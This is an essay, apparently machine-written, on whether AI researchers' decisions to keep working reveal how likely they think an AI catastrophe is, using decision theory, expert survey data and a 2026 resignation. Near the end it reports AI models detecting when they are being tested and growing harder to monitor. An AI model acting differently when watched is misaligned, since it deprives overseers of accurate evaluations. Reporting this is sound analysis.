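# Whether researchers' career choices reveal how likely they think an AI catastrophe is

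## What a career choice can and cannot show about a belief

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to artificial intelligence causing a catastrophe for humanity. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence. Many researchers who build AI systems put their p(doom) at 10 percent or higher and continue that work. Some observers conclude that these researchers do not mean what they say. Others believe them but think they lack the resolve to act on their belief. Many of the researchers see no conflict between their p(doom) and their job.

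The dispute rests on an old idea that what people do is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want or believe from their choices. This works well for some beliefs. For example, someone who says the ice will hold but refuses to walk on it probably doubts that it will. A career in AI is harder to interpret, because the choice depends on much besides how likely the person thinks a catastrophe is.

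### One researcher, three verdicts

A hypothetical researcher, Nora, answers a questionnaire by putting the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct at 10 percent. She then goes back to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. (Safety research, by contrast, aims to make the systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophe.) She finds a cheaper way to train large models, her employer adopts it, and she continues this kind of work for years.

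Nora cannot avoid an extinction by changing jobs, so her choice of job is weaker evidence against her estimate than it would be if she could. Her case looks a little like that of an engineer who gives a bridge a one in ten chance of collapsing and then drives across it every morning. But the engineer could take another road, so most people would stop believing the engineer's estimate.

One possibility is that she is insincere and does not hold the credence she states. Her actual credence would then probably be much lower than 10 percent, and she would need some reason for giving the higher figure, such as wanting to sound thoughtful or to make her field seem important. In a milder case, she made up a number to fill the box. She did not lie, but she has no settled credence.

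Another verdict is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means intentionally acting against one's own judgment of what is best, all things considered. Nora isn't akratic just because she stays while sincerely believing that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. She must also have concluded that leaving would be better, after weighing her salary, her colleagues, who would replace her and anything else that matters to her. Likewise, a smoker who thinks cigarettes are dangerous is akratic only if she has also decided that they aren't worth it and that she should quit.

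The remaining verdict is that Nora is neither insincere nor irrational. She holds the credence, and staying is at least as good as leaving, given what she cares about and how she thinks her work affects the risk. She may still be selfish, or badly wrong about the effects of her work, and other people may reasonably blame her for either.

Her conduct is the same under all three. There are also in-between states, such as half-belief, in which a person accepts a claim in argument but does not feel or habitually act as if it were true. In such cases, there may be no clear answer to whether she means it.

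### From a crossroads to Savage's axioms

Attempts to infer the strength of people's beliefs from their actions go back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose essay "Truth and Probability" (1926) proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. In one example, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road he thinks is right, then sees someone across the fields who could tell him for certain. Suppose the detour to ask would take time c, the wrong road would waste time L, and the traveller's credence that he chose correctly is p. Asking is worthwhile as long as c is less than (1 − p)L. An observer who knows L and the longest detour the traveller would make can therefore set c to that length and calculate p = 1 − c/L. If the wrong road would waste an hour and he would spend at most fifteen minutes asking, he is 75 percent sure he chose correctly.

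The example works because the observer knows how bad taking the wrong road would be and because asking removes all of the danger, but neither is true in Nora's case.

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote that a person's probability for an event is "revealed by the conditions under which he would be disposed to bet". *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) treats this claim as the promise on which this whole branch of decision theory rests. For example, someone who will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains has a credence in rain of 30 percent.

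In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage seemed to show that a person's choices alone are enough to determine a unique probability for every event. He started only with preferences between acts, where an act is anything that yields some outcome in each possible state of the world, and set out axioms for those preferences. One axiom requires that a person who prefers one prize to another still prefers it whichever event occurs. Another requires that the event a person would rather bet on stays the same when the prize changes. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum over all states of the probability of the state times the value of the act's outcome in that state.

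Economists had meanwhile begun to treat preferences in a similar way, starting with Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on consumer demand. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) describe the attitude behind this approach as behaviourism, the view that beliefs and preferences are only constructs for redescribing what people do. They argue against this view, which they note kept its influence in economics after psychologists had dropped it. The suspicion that Nora's "real" p(doom) is whatever her job implies is a popular version of the same view.

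### The credence is not in the decision

Suppose that Nora is entirely rational by her own standards and asks whether to stay. Let B be the value of staying over her best alternative, counting everything she cares about except the catastrophe. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens. If she stays, its probability is p₁; if she leaves, it is p₀. Staying is then worth B − p₁L to her and leaving is worth −p₀L, so she should stay if

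B > (p₁ − p₀)L.

The difference p₁ − p₀ is her marginal effect, m, which is the change in the probability of catastrophe if she stays rather than leaves. Under this rule, she should stay if B exceeds mL. Nearly all of the 10 percent risk is present whichever she chooses, so it cancels out.

Nora's credence still limits how large her marginal effect can be. Since she expects to stay, the 10 percent she reports is roughly p₁, and because p₀ cannot fall below zero, her effect cannot exceed ten percentage points. It could be a hundred thousand times smaller. Its size depends largely on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she did not. If a rival team would find her training method three months later, her departure delays that result by three months.

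Under the rule, a less worried researcher can therefore resign while a more worried one stays, so inferring their beliefs from their careers can get the order backwards. Suppose two researchers would each accept at most a one in a million chance of causing the catastrophe in exchange for the job's benefits. Nora thinks a catastrophe is 10 percent likely but that her work adds only one in ten million to the chance, so she stays. Her colleague thinks it is 2 percent likely, but she leads a project that nobody else could run and thinks her work adds one in a hundred thousand, so she resigns.

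The marginal effect can also be negative, as safety researchers usually hope theirs is. The right-hand side of the rule then falls below zero, and staying makes sense even in a job worse than the alternatives. A capabilities researcher can believe the same about herself if she thinks a more reckless person would otherwise have her job. Such beliefs are convenient to hold and may not be true.

A small effect is not automatically an excuse, because L may be enormous. If Nora weighs every living person's life equally, one chance in ten million of killing eight billion people comes to 800 expected deaths. She might judge that no job is worth that but stay anyway, in which case akrasia is a possible explanation. If she mainly counts the loss of her own life and her family's, the same effect is negligible to her. Her career alone does not show which way she counts the loss.

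A resignation is slightly more informative than a decision to stay. If the colleague left because of the risk, she judged m to be at least B/L. Since m cannot exceed her credence, her credence was also at least B/L, which with these numbers is only one in a million. Staying sets no upper limit on credence, because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent but thinks she cannot change the outcome can follow the rule and keep her job.

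### Two people who bet alike

Bets seem to avoid this difficulty because a bettor tries to benefit from how the world goes, not to change it, so the marginal effect doesn't matter (Baccelli 2015, *Do bets reveal beliefs?*). But bets on a catastrophe mislead for a different reason. Baccelli gives the example of a foreigner who wants to know who will win an election and watches how a local expert bets. The expert believes a certain candidate will win, but she also thinks his victory would be so disastrous that no winnings would matter to her afterwards. She therefore doesn't bet on him, and the foreigner concludes that he will lose.

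People with different credences in an AI catastrophe can put the same price on a ticket that pays one dollar if it occurs. Suppose one buyer's credence is 10 percent, but she values a dollar in the catastrophe at a fifth of its normal worth, perhaps because there would be little left to buy. The winning dollar then has a weight of 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 for her, and a dollar in the world without a catastrophe has a weight of 0.90. The most she will pay for the ticket is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2 cents. A second buyer, whose credence is 2.2 percent and who values the dollar fully, will pay the same. So will a third, whose credence is 50 percent and who values a dollar in the catastrophe at a forty-fifth of the normal amount. No bet of this kind can distinguish the three buyers if the stake is small enough to leave their circumstances unchanged.

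Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, meaning that how much a person values a prize depends on which state of the world it arrives in. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane set out the problem in 1990, and the economist Edi Karni has urged his colleagues to take it seriously since. Baccelli gives a short general proof. If you multiply a person's probability for each state by some positive factor, chosen so that the probabilities still add up to one, and divide the value of everything in that state by the same factor, every product of probability and value stays the same. Choices depend only on these products, so the person's choices don't change either.

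Even when a person's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, his method can assign probabilities that differ from the person's beliefs. Baccelli shows this with a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that he thinks is equally likely to cure or kill her. If her death would make him more cautious with money, or turn him into an ascetic who prefers to have less of it, his bets violate at least one axiom, so a theorist can tell that something is wrong. If he would instead enjoy each dollar half as much without her, his preferences satisfy every axiom, but Savage's method assigns her death a probability of one third. If nothing would matter to him after her death, the method assigns it a probability of zero.

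The amount someone would pay for a bet on human extinction doesn't show how likely they think it is, because they wouldn't be alive to use the winnings. A person who is 40 percent sure of extinction and a person who thinks it impossible will both pay nothing for a ticket that pays out afterwards.

Nora's shares, pension and reputation will likewise be worth little or nothing if there is a catastrophe, whichever job she takes. Suppose she believes she has no influence on the outcome and is choosing between two jobs, worth V and W to her if there is no catastrophe. If p is the probability she gives to a catastrophe, she prefers the first job when (1 − p)V is greater than (1 − p)W. The factor 1 − p cancels again, so she makes the same choice whether p is 1 percent or 60 percent. However, someone who expects a catastrophe soon has a reason to avoid long training and distant rewards, so a decision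 to begin a six-year doctorate may be better evidence of what someone believes than a decision to stay in a well-paid job.

Savage answered Aumann by redescribing the prizes to include whether Mr. Smith's wife survives, so that he bets for "fifty dollars and she is alive" or "fifty dollars and she is dead". As Baccelli objects, the method then requires Mr. Smith to have preferences about impossible arrangements, such as one that delivers "fifty dollars and she is alive" if she dies.

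The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze looked instead at cases where people can influence the event. He reasoned that what someone will give up to make a bad outcome less likely shows how bad she thinks it is, and that once her values are known, her probabilities can be inferred. For AI risk, this method requires knowing how much a career choice changes the probability of catastrophe, which is itself disputed. Without agreement on that, nobody can work out from Nora's choice how bad she thinks a catastrophe would be.

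Karni and David Schmeidler proposed the more direct remedy of having Mr. Smith rank hypothetical lotteries over outcomes like "fifty dollars and the operation has failed", with the probabilities supplied. His rankings isolate his values, and dividing those values out of his real bets leaves his beliefs. But nobody can offer him such lotteries, so he has to say what he would prefer. Baccelli concluded in the earlier paper that any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. In the later one he argues that, under further assumptions, choices can be enough for some people who depart from expected utility. Even so, the best-developed remedy requires asking Nora questions, though the sceptic wanted to avoid relying on her words.

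### Belief without a bet

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, the philosopher Hausman (2000) argued that choices reveal preferences only if the observer already knows what the chooser believes. Romeo drinks poison beside a living Juliet because he thinks she is dead, so it would be absurd to infer that he prefers death to life with her. Hausman advised abandoning the notion of revealed preference altogether, since economists' theories can refer to mental states and still be testable. Combined with Mr. Smith's case, his point makes the inference circular, because an observer needs to know the belief to infer the preference and the preference to infer the belief. Nora's career supplies only one inequality, B > mL, with three unknowns, none of which is her credence.

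The method also has trouble with weakness of will, or akrasia. If whatever people choose counts by definition as what they prefer, nobody can act against a preference, and the definition rules out akrasia without any evidence. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, urge economists to study models in which a choice can support a conclusion other than that the person prefers the chosen option. Anyone who accuses Nora of akrasia needs such a model, as well as evidence of her judgment other than her choice of job.

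A deeper objection is that a credence, or degree of belief, may not be a disposition to bet. In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who has credences about the world around him but no preferences. He would not prefer either side of any bet. If a credence were simply a disposition to bet, he could not have one, yet he seems to. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that philosophers should treat credence as a basic notion rather than try to define it by betting.

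A bet can also change what it is supposed to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, by Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz, is about the difference between how likely a person thinks an event is and how likely she thinks it would be if she bet on it. In an example that Baccelli takes from Drèze, an archer who stands to win a hundred dollars by missing the target will take the bet and miss on purpose, so his willingness to bet is little evidence of how good his aim is. People who join an AI company because they expect to make it safer are in a similar position, since their choice is meant to change the odds that an observer wants to infer from it.

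These objections defeat the definition, but part of Ramsey's idea still holds, because a credence that made no difference to any of a person's choices, actual or possible, would hardly be a belief. The monk is a strange case because he wants nothing. Nora wants many things, presumably including for people not to die, so if she sincerely thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, that ought to affect some of her choices.

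Under the decision rule, her staying in the job is poor evidence of what she believes, because she would give up a lot by leaving and may change the risk very little. Easy actions are better evidence, and so are actions with a large effect on the risk. If she could halve the risk by giving up her career, the right-hand side of the rule would be five percent of L, and a refusal would be very hard to reconcile with both her 10 percent estimate and ordinary concern for other people. Nobody has that option, but she can support a safety measure that takes an afternoon, tell her manager that a release worries her, or at least read the evidence on a danger she rates at one in ten. If she does none of this over many years and shows no discomfort about it, it becomes reasonable to doubt that she believes the 10 percent figure. Even then, a belief that nothing she does will help would explain part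 of her inaction.

### Ten percent of what, and by when

All of this assumes that observers know which event Nora's probability refers to. People use p(doom) for the extinction of humanity, for its disempowerment (humans survive but no longer control their own future), and for a looser range of bad outcomes that can include tyranny or a future much worse than it might have been. Someone who expects extinction has no reason to save for the years after it, but someone who fears disempowerment may think that people will still live in comfort, which would make a pension sensible. A person whose 10 percent includes a bad political outcome might well want to be inside an AI company, with money and influence, when it happens.

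The expected date of extinction matters as much as its probability. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, is about 1 percent a year, enough to affect a decision about retirement savings or a long degree. The same 10 percent spread from now to 2100 is about 0.14 percent a year, or about 1.4 percent in the first decade. A researcher with the second belief could live almost exactly like a colleague who thinks the risk is zero.

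Some people also give a probability that assumes some condition, such as that someone builds AI more capable than humans, or that nobody makes further progress on safety. Nora might put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent without further safety progress, but at 3 percent overall because she expects that progress. An observer who heard only "10 percent" would then be testing her career against a belief she never expressed.

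## The surveyed researcher who reports 10 percent and keeps publishing

Nora's questionnaire has a real counterpart, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it four times since 2016. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues for AI research. Of the around 20,000 people it contacted, 2,778 took part, or about 15 percent.

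*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which nearly all respondents considered a catastrophe twice. They first had to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Later, they each answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figures below come from the published paper and its preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

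| Event that respondents judged | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

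Nora's 10 percent is a common answer, though the median was 5 percent for most wordings of the question. The means are higher because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. One in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25 percent or more.

About 68 percent of the surveyed researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone who reports a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may well expect AI to turn out good overall.

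AI Impacts released the 2024 round of its survey in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 researchers answered, that over half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or comparable disempowerment, and that 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority. In 2023, 70 percent did. Most of the 2024 respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so a wish to advertise a powerful product can hardly explain their answers.

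### How much weight the numbers can bear

A 15 percent response rate is a problem if worry affects who responds. In a comment below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum reader named lilly suspected that unworried researchers had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he objected to their existential-risk framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

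Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers such complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Of those who answered any question in 2023, 95 percent reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any about extinction.

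Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably overrepresented. But only 10.3 percent of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of that group. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents, people like Dietterich, stayed away because of their opinions. They would make up 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If they all put the risk at zero and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the share giving at least 10 percent on the broadest extinction question would fall from 47 to 43 percent. A much larger group of unworried non-respondents would lower it further, and analyzing the responses cannot rule one out.

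*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40 to 60 percent range to nearly the same question. This gives some idea of the effect of strong self-selection. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the gap between them and the researchers in the Expert Survey, but those researchers clearly were not as self-selected as the Harvard audience.

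A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers seems to point the other way. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". Grace replies that the survey had a 4 percent response rate and that its team did not make clear how it selected the population. The two surveys' results may not conflict, since a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which 86 percent of the Expert Survey's respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

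A bigger difficulty with holding researchers to their answers is that many of them may have made up a number on the spot. The last row of the table suggests this. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, the event in the second row. Yet respondents gave it a median twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers, but two random groups with settled views should not differ in that direction.

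Grace and colleagues acknowledge a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events. A "5 percent" from someone unused to small probabilities might therefore just mean "unlikely". Grace and colleagues reply that their respondents have quantitative training, and that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures.

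Grace also calculated the median for respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. It was 5 percent too. She takes this to prove that committed worriers do not produce the headline figure, and she is right. But people who had hardly considered the question also gave the same median answer as everyone else, as one would expect if people naturally write 5 percent when a danger seems real but unlikely.

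An improvised figure is also weak evidence that a researcher is acting against her own judgment, because someone who first weighs the risk while filling in a survey has hardly concluded that she should quit. Grace herself treats the forecasts as rough estimates. She argues that they are valuable because they disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they do seem good enough for that. The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

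### The people who left are not in the sample

The puzzle also comes partly from how AI Impacts chose its sample. It invited people who had published within the past year. A researcher who leaves the field because of the risk soon stops publishing, so AI Impacts no longer invites her. The worried people in the table are therefore mostly those who stayed, regardless of what proportion of worried researchers leave.

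The six venues publish work on safety, fairness, medical imaging and many other topics, so not all of the respondents do capabilities research. The table doesn't show how many respondents both report 10 percent and work on making the most advanced systems more capable.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that safety researchers, academics and engineers differed in how concerned they were about AI risk. Overall, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

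Beliefs and jobs are therefore correlated, which gives some support to the view that a career reveals a belief, but the influence could run either way. Worried people may choose safety work, but the work may also make people worried, since it involves reading all day about how systems could fail, among colleagues who already take the danger seriously. Similarly, an engineer whose salary depends on a product has a motive to think the product is harmless. Or something earlier, such as the friends a person had as a student, may have shaped both the belief and the job.

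A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Someone would have to record researchers' estimates and then follow the same people for years to see whether those who said 10 percent changed jobs more often than those who said 1 percent. The Expert Survey has published comparisons between successive groups of authors, but not between one person's answer and her later career. Even if a follow-up study found that few of the worried researchers left, they might not have believed their own figure, or they might have believed it and thought leaving was pointless.

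### Why worried researchers say they stay

In June 2023, shortly after many prominent AI researchers signed a public statement about extinction risk, some observers attributed the signatures to hidden motives. *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (Eth, 2023) instead offered seven ordinary reasons why worried researchers might keep working, without defending or criticizing the people who rely on them.

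Some researchers think their own work isn't the risky kind. Some think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as humans in all areas, is so far off that working on AI is fine for now. Others think AGI will come regardless and is more likely to go well if they are involved. Eth's remaining explanations are about what people value or hope for. Some value science for its own sake. Some hope AGI will bring benefits large enough to justify a risk of extinction, or that it will protect against other global catastrophes. A few think AGI would be worth having even if it caused human extinction.

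An ordinary university researcher who has no influence over a large company and no unusual views about AI replacing humanity is most likely to justify continuing to publish on the grounds that her own topic is harmless or that the danger is far off.

Suppose a colleague in Nora's department uses machine learning to detect tumors in scans. If she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks it would come from large general-purpose systems, her own work has almost no effect on the risk, and nothing in her career conflicts with her estimate. Many of the 2,778 respondents could truthfully say something similar.

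Methods developed for one purpose often get used for others, which weakens this reason. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came out of work on machine translation at Google in 2017. A researcher who makes training cheaper for one purpose has usually made it cheaper for others, and an academic who publishes nothing dangerous may still train students who go on to join the leading companies. Nora, who found a cheaper way to train large models, cannot use this reason at all.

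A researcher who says she stays in AI because her topic, such as tumor detection, is harmless should be able to name topics that aren't, and should hesitate before moving into one. If she takes a job training frontier models as soon as a company offers it, her topic's harmlessness was not what kept her in AI.

Researchers had more reason in 2023 than they do now to think the danger was distant. Survey respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar-sounding question, about machines that could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the forecast didn't reach 50 percent until 2116. A researcher with the later date in mind could reasonably think that others would rediscover any result of hers long before it mattered, and that there was plenty of time to make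 the technology safe.

Grace and colleagues showed some of their survey respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. On that view, a researcher who worries about the problem has no particular reason to leave her current work.

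If researchers keep publishing because advanced AI seems far off, that reason should weaken as the forecast dates get closer. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast for roughly this kind of AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

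A researcher who said in 2023 that she would reconsider whether to stay in the field when AGI looked closer has since had reason to, even if she still thinks dangerous AI is decades away. If she hasn't revisited the question, her belief that AGI was far off probably wasn't why she stayed.

### One chance in ten million

A simpler reason for staying is that hardly any individual makes much difference. This applies even to people whose work is relevant and who think the danger is near.

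A rough calculation shows how little. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 10 percent, and divide it equally among 100,000 people who contribute to AI. Each share is one in a million. Suppose also that if any of them had stayed out of the field, other people would have done nine-tenths of her work anyway. Her marginal effect is then

0.10 ÷ 100,000 × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million.

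This makes almost no difference to her own safety. It is about the risk of dying on an eight-mile drive, at the American rate of a little over one road death per hundred million miles driven. If she values her own life at 10 million dollars, a round figure close to those American regulators use, she should be willing to pay one dollar to avoid the risk, or four dollars to protect a partner and two children as well. Under the decision rule, a researcher who cares only about herself and her family would keep her job even if the alternative were nearly as good, and she could still fully believe in the 10 percent.

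*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the cynical view that researchers assume someone else will build the technology, so they might as well get rich before they die. It allows that this view may contain a grain of truth, but warns that simple game-theoretic stories often misunderstand real people. The same calculation would work equally well for someone less cynical, such as an academic on a modest salary who likes her students.

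The result is very different for someone who gives every person's life the same weight and so has to count 800 expected deaths, or 20 a year over a forty-year career. Few people would take a job they knew would kill 20 strangers a year, however much they enjoyed it.

A tiny effect explains why a self-interested researcher stays, but it does not justify an impartial researcher's decision to stay. Most people are somewhere in between, and whether they may morally favor their own lives is a separate dispute.

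An impartial researcher might fairly answer that her work also brings benefits. But if she counts one ten-millionth of the harm, she should count a similarly small fraction of the cures and the wealth. The fraction cancels out, so her choice depends on whether AI development as a whole is worth the risk. If it is, she has a good reason to stay, regardless of how small her contribution is.

### Why tiny effects add up

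Philosophers described the general problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one of 100 villagers' lunches. Later the bandits begin to have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, so instead of taking one villager's whole lunch, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

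Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as the corresponding fraction of a noticeable one. For example, a bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 plates has taken a whole lunch. Similarly, Nora adds a negligible risk to each person's life, but across 8 billion people that risk adds up to 800 expected deaths.

Unlike the bandits, who certainly take the beans, Nora almost certainly changes nothing, because in all likelihood the catastrophe either happens with or without her or does not happen at all. Derek Parfit discusses such cases in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral mathematics. One mistake is to ignore very small chances even when they affect a very large number of people or when people take them very many times. An engineer would make this mistake by neglecting a one-in-a-million chance that a nuclear reactor component fails on a given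 day, because with many components, reactors and days, someone will soon have taken that chance a million times.

Industries that can kill hundreds of people at once reason in Parfit's way. Airliner designers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a billion per flight hour, a hundredth of Nora's one in ten million. Someone could still dismiss Nora's chance as too small to count, but she would have to explain why the threshold should be higher for a risk to everyone than for a risk to a single aircraft.

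Parfit's chapter also contains the best objection to the way the calculation starts, which is that dividing a total among the participants does not show what difference each of them makes. In another of his examples, a rescuer can join three others in raising a lift that will save 100 trapped miners, or she can go elsewhere and save ten people by herself. If she goes elsewhere, a substitute will take her place and the miners will still survive. Her equal share of the joint rescue would be 25 lives, which is more than ten, but 110 people live if she goes elsewhere and only 100 if she joins the others.

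Dividing a 10 percent risk equally among 100,000 people doesn't show how much any one of them could reduce it by quitting. If any 90,000 of them would have created the same danger, one resignation has no effect. If two people each have an essential skill that nobody else has, either could remove the whole 10 percent by refusing to help build the dangerous system, so their marginal effects add up to 20 percent. The nine-tenths discount for work that others would do anyway is meant to correct for this, but both the discount and the figure of 100,000 are guesses.

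Grace and colleagues asked respondents to the Expert Survey to imagine that only half as much of various inputs had been available over the past decade. Respondents thought that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed AI less than halving the fall in the cost of computing. This is consistent with any single researcher having a small effect, but so many respondents answered "0 percent" or "100 percent" that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

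Some people also contribute much more to the risk than others. Suppose 1,000 people at the leading companies account for half of the risk and the other 99,000 contributors for the rest, with the same discount as before. Each person in the small group then raises the probability of a catastrophe by one in 200,000, or 40,000 expected deaths, and each person in the large group by about one in 20 million, or 400 expected deaths. Some people's work instead makes a catastrophe less likely.

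It is still hard to reconcile the impartial researcher's choice to keep publishing with the 10 percent she reports. Even if the original estimate were a hundred times too high, her work would still add eight expected deaths. The self-interested researcher still has little to fear, since even in the small group her own added risk of death is one in 200,000, which she might accept for a job she loves.

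### What worried researchers want everyone to do

If Nora stays only because leaving would accomplish nothing, she should favor measures that apply to everyone at once. Grace and colleagues asked about something similar. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, and asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress.

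The belief that one person's resignation would change too little doesn't explain all of these answers. In the same survey, 47 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress was in that group, about 12 percent of researchers put the risk that high and still did not want AI to slow down. They may expect great benefits, think that a slower pace would not make AI safer, or not have taken their own figure very seriously.

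Opinion may have shifted since. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys used different questions, so their results don't show an exact trend. A researcher who wants the whole field to slow down but keeps publishing in the meantime is not obviously inconsistent, any more than a driver who supports a lower speed limit but keeps up with traffic.

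She might still be able to do more than wait. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes that researchers at the leading companies pledge to pause their work together under certain conditions. Such a pledge might not succeed, and signing one might endanger a career. But if it took effect only after enough colleagues had signed, a worried researcher who refused would need some reason other than that her own contribution is small.

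## Coxon and Hubinger: two researchers with the same fear, one of whom resigned

A survey of people who still work in AI misses those who quit because of the danger. Jacob Coxon quit for that reason in September 2026, but Evan Hubinger, a colleague who publicly agreed with him about the danger, stayed.

Coxon, who was 27, did capabilities research on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent more than two years at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic, which has long pitched itself as the more safety-minded company, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). On September 8 he announced on X that he had resigned, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more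 capable than any human.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, in his view, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act responsibly. He added that executives who sounded measured in the press had expressed fear to him in private.

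Within a day Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduced. He put the probability at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. According to midian182's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, he thought the risk from current models was low. He worried about AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

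### Why one left and the other had joined

Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He was afraid that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had also watched the models become harder to monitor. They could detect when researchers were testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. This, combined with the race, was his breaking point.

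He also thought that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such systems, and that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

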